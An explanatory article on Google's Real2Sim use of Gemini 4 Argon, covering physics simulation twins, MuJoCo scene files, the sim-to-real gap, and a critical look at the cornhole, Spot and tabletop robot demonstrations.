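# Real2Sim in Gemini 4 Argon: generating robot training simulations from video

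## How robots are trained in simulation

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose AI model, on October 13, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published the same day, describes a use Google calls Real2Sim, in which the model builds a physics simulation where a robot can practise. The model can work from a robot's camera feed, first-person video or a hand-drawn sketch. In the best-known demonstration, a humanoid robot learned cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a sloping board with a hole in it.

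The general method, real-to-sim, means turning observations of a real scene into a runnable simulation of it.

### Policies and three ways to get one

A robot's policy is the program or neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next action, many times a second. A policy can be a few lines of code that swing an arm along a set path and open the hand at a set moment. It can also be a large neural network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. When Google DeepMind (2026) asked the humanoid Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", a policy turned those words and the camera images into walking and reaching.

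One way to create a policy is to have a person steer the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the images and motor commands, then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. According to Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026), the standard method takes hundreds of expert demonstrations on a real robot, then many test runs on the same robot. Robots break down, the lighting changes between runs, and each new task means starting again.

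Trial and error on the real robot needs no operator to show the motion. The robot makes an attempt, a score records how well it went, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the actions that scored well. The physics is right because the robot is acting in the real world. But early attempts are bad, and each one takes time on a machine. People must also reset the objects, recover from failures and maintain the equipment, according to World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine…* (2026). If a cornhole policy needed 10,000 throws, and each took thirty seconds including the walk to fetch the bag, training one skill on one board would take about 83 hours.

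Either method can also be used in simulation, where an operator steers a simulated arm or a learning algorithm throws simulated bags. A computer can hold many copies of the same scene, so it can run many throws at once. In *Build safe, adaptive physical agents*, Google Cloud advertises that one simulator runs up to 100 times faster on graphics chips, though this is a vendor's maximum and may not apply to a particular scene. Resetting the scene means loading a saved list of numbers. Simulated falls also break nothing, and as Antipov (2026) notes in *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку*, the robot can make mistakes without wearing out its joints.

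Simulation helps with testing as much as with training. World Labs, a company that builds simulated worlds, ran each version of one policy through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. A simulation can also give a learning algorithm quantities that a real robot can hardly measure, such as the exact force at every point of contact.

### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine is software that computes how bodies move and collide. Google's examples use MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, which Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and open-sourced in 2022.

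The engine cuts time into small steps and repeats the same work at each one. MuJoCo's *Computation* divides that work into 26 stages, but the outline is short. From the angle of every joint, the engine works out where every shape is. It checks which shapes touch and lists the contacts. It adds up the forces it can calculate directly: motors, springs, gravity. Then it solves for the forces that depend on everything else, namely the push that keeps a bag from sinking into the board and the friction that slows its slide. The accelerations follow from a version of Newton's second law:

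acceleration = M⁻¹ (τ + Jᵀf − c)

Here M holds the masses and their distribution, τ is the motor and spring forces, c accounts for gravity and the effects of rotation, and f is the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints. The hardest term to compute is f. Once the engine has the accelerations, it updates the velocities and positions, then starts the next step.

Larger time steps reduce computing but make a simulation less accurate. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, from the documentation of another engine, gives a common update rule for a body in free motion, which adds acceleration times the step to the velocity, then adds the new velocity times the step to the position. A dropped bag should fall 4.905 metres in one second. With two-millisecond steps, this rule gives 4.915 metres, an error of one centimetre. With twenty-millisecond steps, it gives 5.003 metres, an error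 of nearly ten centimetres, but needs only a tenth of the computing. Large steps can also make a simulation unstable when it includes stiff springs or forceful motor controllers.

MuJoCo also approximates contact, treating every contact as slightly soft. This makes the calculation fast and stable, but according to MuJoCo's *Overview*, it also makes gradual slip unavoidable in the ordinary model. A simulated beanbag resting on a sloping board creeps downhill unless someone tunes the contact settings. Contact also magnifies small differences, so two throws that start almost identically can end with one bag in the hole and the other on the grass. Because real throws are sensitive in this way too, a simulation can at best match the general pattern of outcomes and can't be relied on to reproduce a particular bounce.

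### What a simulation twin contains

A simulation twin is a physics simulation meant to match one particular real scene in layout, shape, motion and physical behaviour. Google's phrase is "physically calibrated simulation twins". To build one, somebody (or some model) has to supply:

- the shape and position of each object
- the joints that let parts move
- masses and friction
- the robot's motors
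- the cameras
- a test of success

MuJoCo reads most of this from a text file. The invented example below describes a cornhole board and a bag, with distances in metres and masses in kilograms.

```xml
<mujoco>
  <option timestep="0.002"/>
  <default><geom friction="0.4 0.005 0.0001"/></default>
  <worldbody>
    <geom type="plane" size="10 10 0.1"/>
    <camera name="eyes" pos="0 0 1.6" xyaxes="0 -1 0 0 0 1" fovy="60"/>
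    <body name="board" pos="5 0 0.26" euler="0 -10 0">
      <geom type="box" pos="-0.53 0 0" size="0.45 0.30 0.01"/>
      <geom type="box" pos="0.15 0 0"  size="0.07 0.30 0.01"/>
      <geom type="box" pos="0 0.19 0"  size="0.08 0.11 0.01"/>
      <geom type="box" pos="0 -0.19 0" size="0.08 0.11 0.01"/>
    </body>
    <body name="bag" pos="0.4 0 1.0">
      <freejoint/>
      <geom type="box" size="0.075 0.075 0.02" mass="0.45"/>
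    </body>
  </worldbody>
</mujoco>
```

The outermost tag marks the file as a MuJoCo scene, and the option line sets the time step to two milliseconds. The default line gives every shape the same friction. Its three numbers set the friction for sliding, twisting on the spot and rolling, according to comments in a robot-arm file on GitCode. Sliding friction matters most for a bag skidding up a board. The "worldbody" element holds the contents of the scene. The plane is the floor. The camera sits 1.6 metres above the point where the robot stands, faces the board, and has a vertical field of view of 60 degrees.

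The line for the board places it five metres away and tilts it ten degrees, with the far end higher. The four boxes that follow form the board around a gap, because MuJoCo computes collisions only between convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. A long box sits in front of the gap, a short one behind it, and one on either side. The sizes are half-lengths, a convention also used in URLab's *Geometry & Collision*, so the long box measures 90 by 60 by 2 centimetres. The gap is a 16-centimetre square, but a real cornhole hole is round, and a closer match would take more and narrower pieces.

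The board has no joint, so MuJoCo welds it to whatever contains it, which here is the world. It won't shift on the grass however hard the bag hits it. The bag has a joint, the "freejoint", which lets it move and turn in any direction. The last line of the bag's code sets its shape and its mass, 450 grams. If that line had left out the mass, MuJoCo would have used the density of water to calculate it, and the bag would have weighed 900 grams without any error message.

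The cornhole board's twin has no hinges because nothing on the board turns. Rao describes a twin that needs them, a foot-pedal bin whose pedal and lid both swing, with the pedal moving the lid. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists an axis, limits, damping and friction for each hinge, and all of these affect how hard a robot must press.

The file also leaves out the robot, which would normally come from a separate file with its own joints and motors. Some of the motor values a twin needs can't be read from a photograph of the arm. For example, a motor's small rotor makes a geared joint harder to accelerate, and the effect grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a 3:1 gear multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by nine.

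The last step is the test of success, which a programmer writes as separate code because the scene file doesn't define a goal. The test should require the bag to pass down through the hole, because checking only the bag's position can count a miss as a score. Suppose the bag scores whenever its centre is below the board's surface and within eight centimetres, in both directions along the board, of the origin of the board's coordinates, which is the middle of the hole. The near edge of the board is about eight centimetres off the floor and the bag is four centimetres thick, so a bag that slides along the ground and stops under the hole would also score. A learning algorithm trained only on the score could well settle on that throw.

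### Reconstructions, cousins and video models

A simulation twin is most easily confused with a photorealistic 3D reconstruction, which software builds from a set of photographs and which can be viewed from any angle. One popular technique, Gaussian splatting, stores the scene as a cloud of coloured blobs. The result may look far more like the garden than the grey boxes above would, but the blobs have no mass or surface, so a simulated bag would fly straight through them. Objects in the scene can't be pushed until somebody adds collision shapes and physical values. Engineers often combine the two, using the photographic layer to produce the simulated camera's images and plain shapes underneath to calculate contact.

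The objects in a digital cousin can be pushed, but the cousin doesn't copy any real scene exactly. It resembles a real scene in kind and function. A cousin of a cornhole game, for example, might have a board with a different slope or a hole slightly nearer the edge, but still be recognisable as cornhole. Cousins are useful when a robot must handle unfamiliar boards, while a twin suits a robot that will work at one particular board. Builders can start with one and move to the other. World Labs reconstructs one real task, then varies the appearance, clutter, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions. By the definitions here, the first reconstruction is a twin, and versions whose layout and objects differ from it are cousins.

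A video world model is a neural network that predicts future video frames without using a scene file. If its predictions respond to a robot's actions, it can serve as a simulator without explicit objects or equations. The one that Robohub describes has "no physics engine inside". It compresses each image into a compact code, predicts the next code from the robot's action, and decodes the result into a picture, fifteen times a second on a single consumer graphics card. Someone who doubts the friction value in the cornhole file can change it from 0.4 to 0.3 and run the simulation again, but the video model has no such number to change. However, it can predict how a rope bends without anyone first writing down the rules for it.

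Rao lists hand-drawn sketches among the inputs from which Argon reconstructs calibrated twins, but whether the result is a twin depends on what the sketch shows. If it shows a real workbench, the simulation can be a twin, though perhaps a bad one, because a drawing is a poor measurement. If it shows a room that exists only on paper, there is nothing to calibrate the simulation against. The simulation may still be good for training, but "twin" is the wrong word for it unless somebody builds the room.

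The beanbag is harder to simulate because it changes shape, and the file above treats it as a rigid slab. This makes little difference in the air, since the centre of a soft bag follows the same arc as the centre of a stiff one if we ignore drag. It matters much more on the board, where a slab 15 centimetres wide and 21 centimetres from corner to corner can arrive at an angle and get stuck across the 16-centimetre opening. A cloth bag would fold and drop through. MuJoCo can represent a deformable object as a mesh of many small connected bodies, but this takes more computing time and requires someone to find the stiffness values.

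Whether the rigid version still counts as a twin depends on what the robot has to learn from it. World Labs asks a simulation to preserve the dynamics relevant to the task, which seems the right standard, since no simulation matches a scene in every respect. A rigid bag is good enough for learning to hit the board, but not for learning to slide a bag gently into the hole. 何 (2026) reports in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* that the cornhole simulation included the robot's body and the board, and that the final corrections to the release point came from real throws, where the bag's behaviour did not have to be simulated.

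### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation moves to a real robot. The causes may be visual, such as lighting that was missing from the simulated camera images; geometric, such as a board two centimetres from its simulated position; or dynamic, such as a wrong mass, a motor slower than the simulated one or a misjudged surface. Small errors can be enough. For example, a bag that starts sliding up the ten-degree board at three metres per second travels 98 centimetres before it stops if the friction coefficient is 0.3, but only 81 centimetres if it is 0.4. If the simulation uses 0.3 and the real value is 0.4, a throw that just reaches the middle of the hole in simulation stops 17 centimetres short on the real board, and a policy that scored perfectly in simulation misses every time. Engineers can reduce such errors by system identification,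 which adjusts the simulation's parameters until its motion fits measured motion, or train the policy to tolerate them by domain randomization, which varies those parameters between training runs.

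## What Google showed in October 2026

Google announced Argon on September 30, 2026. Kavukcuoglu introduced it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense", a description that did not mention robots. When Google released the model on October 13, Rao published a set of demonstrations that included robots on Google's blog for developers. Two news reports supply much of the remaining detail, one by Antipov on the Russian site SecurityLab on October 19 and one by 何 for a Taiwanese news service a week later. Antipov notes that every published result came from Google's own demonstrations and internal tests, and that nobody outside the company had yet confirmed them.

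### A general model applied to robots

Argon is separate from Gemini Robotics, the line of models that Google DeepMind builds for robots. On July 30, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a version meant for whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork. Four weeks after Argon's release, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the successor to that version as Google's "most capable vision-language-action model". Vision-language-action models output movements, whereas in the October demonstrations Argon outputs text, including program code, which other software has to turn into motion.

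Rao demonstrates this with a simple robotic arm, a fallen mug and a crumpled napkin. Argon received a picture from the arm's wrist camera with a two-centimetre grid drawn over it, along with a short list of ready-made commands such as "grasp", "place" and "move until contact". It wrote a command, the arm carried it out, and a new picture came back. After several turns the mug stood upright with the napkin inside. The suggested number of commands in the prompt is two to four for a rough job and up to twenty for a delicate one.

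This task needed no simulation because the arm could stop and wait between commands. In a throw, the bag leaves the hand within a fraction of a second of the arm starting to swing, which is too soon for a language model to process an image and respond. Argon therefore has to plan the whole motion beforehand, and it can test that motion in a simulation.

Real2Sim is one of four uses of Argon that Rao describes, along with robot control, physical understanding (which includes labelling recordings of robots) and research. The categories overlap, since the Spot robot discussed below appears under robot control although it practised in a simulation twin. Another robot-control example involves no physical robot. Argon steered a pair of hands inside Gemini Omni, a video world model, and arranged five Scrabble tiles to spell "ARGON" in 33 steps. Because the result is a generated video, it doesn't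 show whether a real hand could have made the same moves.

Rao also reports a score of 87% on ERQA, higher than any other frontier model's. ERQA tests how well a model understands and solves physical and spatial problems in three-dimensional scenes. That ability matters because a model that misjudges which object stands in front of another will build a bad twin. But a twin also needs accurate measurements. A model could correctly answer that a bag will hit the front of the board and still place the board ten centimetres from its real position. A score of 87% also leaves about one problem in eight unsolved. Antipov cautions that a high score doesn't prove a robot will succeed at unfamiliar actions outside a prepared setting.

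### The cornhole throw

The cornhole demonstration began with a video of a person throwing beanbags and ended with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, landing seven bags in a row. The process of getting from the video to the robot's throws is called "Video-to-Sim-to-Real".

Argon first tracked the person's arm through the swing and the release. It then mapped the movement onto the robot's joints and hand, which is called retargeting. The robot's body has different proportions, so copying the person's joint angles would not have been enough. If a person's straight arm measures 70 centimetres from shoulder to hand and turns at eight radians (about 1.3 turns) per second, the hand moves at 5.6 metres per second. A 60-centimetre robot arm turning at the same rate moves its hand at only 4.8 metres per second, and a bag released at the same angle flies roughly a quarter less far. To match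 the person's throw, the robot has to swing faster, if its motors allow it, or throw differently. According to Antipov, the system has to choose movements that suit the robot's build, its joints and the capacity of its motors.

The video showed a person in a garden throwing at a different board, so Argon could not use it to locate the robot's board in the laboratory. Argon instead used the cameras in the robot's head to measure that board's position in three dimensions.

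Once the board was located, Argon wrote the code for a physics simulation containing the board and the robot's body. Neither news report makes clear whether Argon described the robot from scratch or loaded an existing model. Loading one seems much more likely, since a robot's description is normally stored in its own reusable file. In that case, people had already supplied the joints, masses and motor limits of the robot, the most complicated object in the scene, and Argon mostly modelled the board and the bag.

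It is harder to establish how well Argon calibrated the simulation. Rao describes Google's twins as "physically calibrated", which for a throwing robot ought to involve system identification based on recorded swings of the real arm. 何 lists four steps in the demonstration, but none is a test of that kind, and the only measurement among them is the position of the board.

A badly calibrated motor in the simulation may not have mattered much for this one skill. In simulation, Argon adjusted the robot's posture and swing until the arm could move through a smooth arc. On the real robot, it observed the result of each throw and shifted the release point by a few centimetres. Such corrections can make up for bad calibration, because Argon only needs to see that the bag fell short to change the release. Argon may have got the swing from the simulation and the aim from the real throws. But these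 corrections don't fix the simulation. If the simulated shoulder is too quick, the next skill that Argon develops in the same simulation will need its own corrections.

Antipov writes in his headline that the robot learned a new trick from a single video. It did need only one human demonstration, but it also needed a measurement of its board, a simulation of its body and a series of real throws with feedback after each one. Antipov notes that the video replaced neither Gemini's earlier training nor the software that already ran the robot. The results of Apollo 2's first real throws, before any correction, would help show how much it learned in simulation. If half of those bags went in, it learned most of the skill there, but if they all landed on the grass, it mainly learned to swing its arm while keeping its balance.

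### What seven successes in a row show

If each throw goes in with probability p and no throw affects the next, the chance of seven successes in seven throws is p⁷. That is about 5% for a robot that succeeds 65% of the time and under 1% for one that succeeds half the time.

If Google decided in advance to make seven throws and report the result whatever it was, a true success rate much below 65% would be hard to believe. The robot might still miss almost never, or it might miss one throw in three and have been lucky. It would have to land 29 bags in a row to support a claimed success rate of 90% equally well.

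The inference is weaker if the robot threw many more bags and Google reported the best run. Antipov notes that Google had not disclosed the full record of attempts before the seven successes. The table gives the chance of at least one run of seven successes for different total numbers of throws.

| True success rate | 7 throws | 20 throws | 50 throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 65% | 5% | 26% | 59% |
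| 80% | 21% | 68% | 96% |

With fifty throws to choose from, the team would more likely than not find seven hits in a row, even if the robot missed about one bag in three. If the team instead kept filming until it got seven in a row, a robot with a 65% hit rate would need 55 throws on average, which is less than half an hour of filming at thirty seconds a throw. A robot that hit only half the time would need 254 throws on average, or a little over two hours.

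The seven successful throws in a row that Google filmed may reflect skill rather than luck. The table assumes a constant success rate, but Argon was still moving the release point during the early throws. The robot should have missed some of those, and the misses shouldn't count against the finished skill. A robot that starts badly and improves could well have a true success rate above 90% by the time it is filmed making seven in a row.

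Google has already built the set-up, so it could easily run a better test that measures Apollo 2's success rate. It could fix the release point, announce the number of throws and publish how many bags landed. At the same pace, 50 throws would take 25 minutes. If 45 of them landed, the true rate would probably lie between 79% and 96%.

The streak does at least show that the process works from end to end. A humanoid robot landed a bag in a hole seven times in a row, using a throw that Argon had worked out from a video and a simulation. Even a 65% success rate would be respectable for a method that starts from a video of someone else throwing, though how respectable depends on the distance of the throw.

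### Spot and the pedal bin

The second demonstration used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics with twelve powered joints in its legs and six in its arm. Spot had to throw soda cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Rao reports that Spot practised on Argon's twin of the bin before stepping on the real pedal.

Standing on three legs is the difficult part. With four feet on the ground, a robot stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the rectangle between them. When it lifts the front-right foot, the rectangle shrinks to a triangle whose long edge runs diagonally under the middle of the body, so a robot with its weight in the middle is about to tip over. It has to lean back and to the left first, while the arm shifts the weight again by reaching out with the can.

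In the video, Spot picks up a can and checks the view from its wrist camera. The video then shows Spot balancing on three legs in MuJoCo. Next, the real robot steps on the pedal, checks that its hand is centred over the open bin and drops the can.

Rao also published the prompt, which shows how much people contributed. It gives the locations of two cans, one behind the robot and one on a black table to its left, names the bin, and specifies the front-right foot. It also points Argon to a "spot-mobile-manipulation" skill, whose name suggests a prepared package for walking and grasping, so Argon didn't have to work out how to make Spot do either. The prompt doesn't mention MuJoCo and has no instruction to practice. Either the skill includes one or Argon decided to practice on its own, which would mean the model worked more independently.

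The prompt also specifies two checking agents. One must confirm that the foot will come down on the pedal, and the other that the hand is over the bin before it lets go. These checks are sensible because the attempt is most likely to fail at those two moments, but they also make the demonstration weaker evidence of the twin's accuracy. The foot check uses the robot's front cameras, so it can catch an error that the simulation introduced. If Argon had placed the simulated pedal five centimetres too far to the left, the practice would have been slightly wrong, but the check would have caught the misplaced foot and the can could still have ended up in the bin.

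The post presents one successful sequence and gives no success rate with or without the simulated practice, so it is unclear how much the twin helped. Spot also had a prepared skill and two checkers. Trials without the simulated practice would have shown whether those were enough for Spot to press the pedal reliably, or whether it fell over without the twin.

### The tabletop experiment

The tabletop experiment is the only one of the three with a before-and-after measurement, and its figures come from Antipov. Argon built a three-dimensional simulation for robotic arms from a single photograph of a work table. It then drew up 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 simulated training episodes, each a complete attempt at one task. After Google used these data, the real robot's success rate rose from 56% to 75%, and the mean time per task fell from 35 seconds to 24.

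In cornhole, Argon worked out one motion for one target, while in the tabletop experiment it produced training data in bulk. If producing data this way works in general, it may be the more useful result, because most robots have to do many small jobs and few need to throw objects.

Together, the two improvements roughly double the robot's successes per hour. At 35 seconds per attempt, a robot makes about 103 attempts an hour, and a 56% success rate gives 58 successes. At 24 seconds it makes 150 attempts, and a 75% success rate gives about 113. This assumes that the reported times cover both failed and successful attempts, and that each attempt starts as soon as the last one ends. It's unclear from Antipov's report whether either assumption holds, so the table includes results under some alternatives.

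| Assumption | Successes per hour before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times cover all attempts | 58 | 113 | 1.95 |
| Times cover successes only, and a failure takes 60 seconds | 44 | 82 | 1.87 |
| Times cover all attempts, plus 30 seconds to reset the table | 31 | 50 | 1.61 |
| Times cover successes only, and a failure takes 10 seconds | 84 | 132 | 1.57 |

The gain stays above 50% in each case. That would be a large improvement for a robot that does paid work, but one that fails one time in four would still need someone nearby.

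Antipov does not give the number of real attempts, so it is unclear how reliable the rise from 56% to 75% is. With 100 attempts before and 100 after, the true improvement would probably be between 6 and 32 percentage points. With 25 of each, it could be anywhere from a slight decline to a gain of 45 points, and the measured rise could be due to chance. The larger sample is the more natural guess, because a company with its own robots can easily make hundreds of attempts.

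It is also unclear what the robot could already do at the start. Its 56% success rate means that it had a working policy, so the experiment measured what extra simulated training added. Almost any extra practice with tables and objects might have helped. To test whether matching this particular table mattered, Google could train a second copy of the policy on the same number of episodes from a digital cousin of the table. If the second policy performed just as well, careful reconstruction from the photograph would be unnecessary, at least for tasks like these. Worse performance would be strong evidence for Real2Sim, because it would show that the twin added something that generic simulation could not.

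Antipov doesn't specify whether the real robot attempted all 77 tasks or only some of them, or whether it worked at the table in the photograph. Success at that table would be enough for a factory whose workbench never changes, but not for a household robot.

### What Google did not publish

The missing throws before the streak are the most obvious gap, but the throwing distance may matter just as much, and neither Antipov nor 何 reports it. From two metres, the direction of a throw can vary by about 4.6 degrees in total and still hit a hole 16 centimetres wide. From eight metres it can vary by about 1.1 degrees, and the robot also has to control the length of the throw more tightly. Seven in a row from eight metres would be impressive even with some failures beforehand. From two metres, the same streak would mostly show that the arm repeats its movements well, which industrial robots have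 done for decades.

The reports also give little detail about human help. People must have brought the bags back, and someone chose the video and set up the cameras. A more important question is whether engineers stepped in when Argon's code failed. A simulation may crash, or let the bag sink through the board, and a person who knows MuJoCo can often find the fault in minutes. If engineers made such fixes, the demonstration shows a capable assistant rather than a model that can build a simulation on its own. For one task, the Spot prompt shows what people asked for at the start, but not what they did afterwards.

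Antipov writes that Google had also not published figures comparing the method with older ones on cost or speed, although 何 reports that work that took weeks now takes hours. Google chose which tasks to show, and the accounts don't give the number of others its researchers tried. Three successes would suggest a robust method if the researchers made only three attempts, but one that still works only in favourable cases if they made thirty.

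Antipov also notes that Google did not show how well the skills work when conditions change. For cornhole, the natural test is to move the board. A fixed throw would miss, but Argon should be able to measure the new position, update the simulation and work out a new swing. If the robot needed twenty real throws to correct its swing for the first position and only two for the second, the simulation would be carrying over something useful between positions. If it needed twenty both times, it would in effect be learning each throw through real practice.

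Outsiders can check some of this themselves. According to 何, developers can use Argon through AI Studio, Google's site for building with its models. Anyone with a camera and a tape measure can therefore ask it for a MuJoCo scene of a real table and measure how far each object is from its position on that table. The cornhole result is harder to repeat because it requires an Apollo 2.

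## Recovering positions, shapes and physical properties from images

The head cameras that Argon used to locate the cornhole board record only pixels, but a simulation twin needs positions in metres. The pinhole relation connects the two:

image size = focal length × real size ÷ distance

The relation treats the camera as a box with a tiny hole, through which light travels in a straight line from each point in the scene to the sensor. Real lenses distort the picture a little, but software can correct for that once the camera is calibrated. Engineers usually give the focal length in pixels so that the image size is also in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a picture 640 pixels wide covers about 56 degrees.

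Suppose a cornhole board 0.61 metres wide spans 60 pixels in such a camera's image. Its distance is 600 × 0.61 ÷ 60, or 6.1 metres. But a toy board 6.1 centimetres wide would span the same 60 pixels from 61 centimetres away. If every size and distance in a scene shrinks by the same factor, the factor cancels and the image stays the same. Geometry alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a small scene nearby from a large one far away with a single camera.

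Small errors in the image matter even when the width is right. If the software finds the edges of the board two pixels too close together, it measures 58 pixels and places the board 6.3 metres away. If it finds them two pixels too far apart, it places the board 5.9 metres away. Either error moves the board by about 20 centimetres, more than the width of the hole. A two-pixel error in sideways position moves the board only two centimetres, so a camera measures direction much more accurately than distance.

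The distance error grows with the square of the distance. At half the distance, the board spans 120 pixels and a two-pixel error changes its estimated distance by five centimetres. A robot could walk up to the board, measure it there and walk back, though it would have to keep track of how far it had walked. Software can also fit all four corners and the hole at once, which averages out some of the error in any one edge.

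### What fixes the scale

A familiar object can supply the missing size. Regulation cornhole boards are two feet (0.61 metres) wide, so a model that recognises one can use that width. The method fails if the board is homemade and a different size. For example, if it is 55 centimetres wide and 5.5 metres away, a model that assumes the regulation width will place it 60 centimetres too far back. The calculated distance also depends on the camera's focal length, which software has to estimate for a video from an unknown phone. A 5% error in focal length causes a 5% error in distance.

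Gravity can also determine the scale of a video. A falling bag accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared whatever its size. In the example camera's image, a bag flying past 6.1 metres away accelerates downward at about 965 pixels per second squared. A scale model filmed from a tenth of the distance would show ten times that acceleration. This method works only if the video plays at true speed and the bag moves roughly side-on to the camera.

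Software can locate a point seen in two images by drawing a line from each camera through the point's position in its image and finding where the lines cross. For two cameras side by side, the point's distance equals the focal length times the separation between the cameras, divided by the shift in the point's position between the images. Software needs to know the separation to recover the scale. Video from a phone carried around a table is enough to recover the shapes of the objects on it, but not their sizes, unless the phone's motion sensors or an object of known size supply a length. A robot can use its joint angles to calculate how far its camera moved.

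A camera at a known height can also locate anything that rests on a known flat surface. Each pixel corresponds to one line from the camera, and the object must sit where that line meets the surface. The mug-and-napkin demonstration uses this method. Rao's prompt includes a "deproject" command, which takes a pixel and the height of a plane and returns a position in the robot's coordinates. Argon only has to choose the pixel, because the software around it already contains the calibration.

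The table compares these methods for the board 6.1 metres away, with the same focal length of 600 pixels.

| Method | What must be known | Distance error from two pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One view of the board's width | Width of the board | 20 cm |
| Two cameras 6 cm apart | Separation | 1.5 to 3 m |
| Two views 50 cm apart | Separation | 25 cm |
| Camera 1.6 m above flat ground | Height and tilt of the camera | 8 cm |

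Good stereo software matches image patches to a fraction of a pixel, so a pair of cameras in a robot's head does better in practice than the figure in the second row. At a tenth of a pixel, the error falls to about ten centimetres. The last row has the best figure, but that figure depends on knowing the tilt of the head accurately. If the camera's assumed tilt is off by one degree, the board's estimated position shifts by about 40 centimetres.

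Depth sensors avoid much of this by measuring a distance for every pixel. Some measure how long a pulse of light takes to return, while others project a pattern and use it to triangulate distance. They work well on a table indoors, but glass and polished metal cause errors, and many sensors lose accuracy in sunlight or beyond a few metres.

### Finding the right pixels

All of these calculations depend on identifying the right pixels. A model that confuses a board's shadow with its edge, or one can with the can behind it, will measure the wrong thing, however precise the calculation.

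Models still make such errors often enough to matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

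The 73% depends partly on how many of the exam's questions involve pictures and on how the researchers selected them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also revealed consistent weaknesses in models.

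A twin needs many visual judgements, so occasional mistakes add up. If a scene takes 20 judgements and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 54% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Most of these mistakes, such as simulating three mugs on a table instead of four, would be easy to catch by comparing the simulation with a photograph, but a board placed 20 centimetres too far back is harder to notice.

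### Hidden surfaces

A camera captures only the near side of an object, but a physics engine needs the whole shape. *PhysTwin* (Jiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed ropes, cloth, stuffed animals and parcels from video. To fill in the unseen parts, it used software to cut the object out of one picture and sharpen it, then used TRELLIS, a neural network, to generate a complete 3D surface, or mesh, from the result. A coding agent can call tools like these from its own script.

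The generated mesh resembled the object but had errors in scale, pose and shape. Jiang and colleagues corrected them in stages. Their software matched points on the mesh to points in the photograph and used the matches to rotate the mesh to the correct orientation. It then adjusted the size and position until the matched points agreed with the depth measurements, bent the mesh where it still didn't fit, and checked that no part of it blocked a point the camera had seen.

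These corrections depend on points that a camera saw. The network still has to guess the far side of an object from the objects in its training data. The guess will usually be good for a ball or a box, but it is less reliable for a mug whose handle points away from the camera, because the network may omit or misplace the handle.

Hollow objects cause different problems. If the mesh closes the top of an open bin, simulated cans bounce off the top instead of falling in. Even a perfect mesh of an open bin has to be split into convex pieces for MuJoCo. If the mesh is a solid block of 54 litres, MuJoCo's default density gives the bin a mass of 54 kilograms.

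The precision a shape needs depends on the task. A cornhole board can be a centimetre too wide without much effect on a throw. But if a plug measures 10 millimetres and its socket 10.2, a simulated plug that is 3% too large won't fit, so the robot can't learn to insert it by practising in simulation. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem with shapes that engineers vary on purpose to create more training data. Standard methods often distort the surfaces that have to fit together, so the parts either overlap or no longer fit. Ma's method preserves those surfaces and changes the rest of the object.

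### Hinges and other joints

Joints are easiest to recover from motion. When a lid opens, every point on it moves along an arc around the hinge. Software can track a few of these points, work out how far the lid has turned, and calculate the position of the hinge from the centre of the arcs. If the tracked points all move by the same amount in the same direction, the part slides like a drawer.

The accuracy of the estimated hinge position depends on how far the part moves. Suppose the front edge of a lid is 30 centimetres from the hinge. If the lid opens by 10 degrees, the edge moves 5.2 centimetres, and a half-centimetre error in measuring that movement puts the estimated hinge almost three centimetres from its true position, even if the angle is exactly right. If the lid opens by 60 degrees, the edge moves 30 centimetres and the same error shifts the estimate by only half a centimetre.

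If the simulation misplaces the hinge of a cupboard door by three centimetres, the robot's hand follows the wrong path, and after 60 degrees of opening the real handle is three centimetres from where the robot expects it to be. A loose grip might tolerate that error, but a stiff arm with a firm grip would pull against the hinge, and either the hand would slip or the arm would stop.

From a single photograph of a closed object, a model has to infer the joint from the kind of object. This often works, since a cupboard door with its handle on the left almost always has its hinges on the right. But a photograph of Rao's foot-pedal bin, closed, doesn't show how far the lid rises for each centimetre of pedal travel or how hard the spring pushes back. A model can guess both from other bins, but somebody has to step on the pedal to check the guess.

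### Fitting physical values to motion

In system identification, an engineer chooses the physical values that make the squared difference between real and simulated motion as small as possible:

best θ = the θ that minimises Σₜ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t, θ)‖²

Here θ is the list of unknown values, such as friction and damping. The real position at time t is x_real(t), and x_sim(t, θ) is the simulated position for those values. The sum runs over all recorded moments. Squaring gives large differences more weight and stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling.

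For example, a block might start sliding across a level table at one metre per second and stop after 17 centimetres. Friction slows it with a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Dividing the force by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, so a block with starting speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg). In simulation, the block slides 20.4 centimetres with a friction coefficient of 0.25, 17.0 with 0.30 and 14.6 with 0.35, so the search settles near 0.30.

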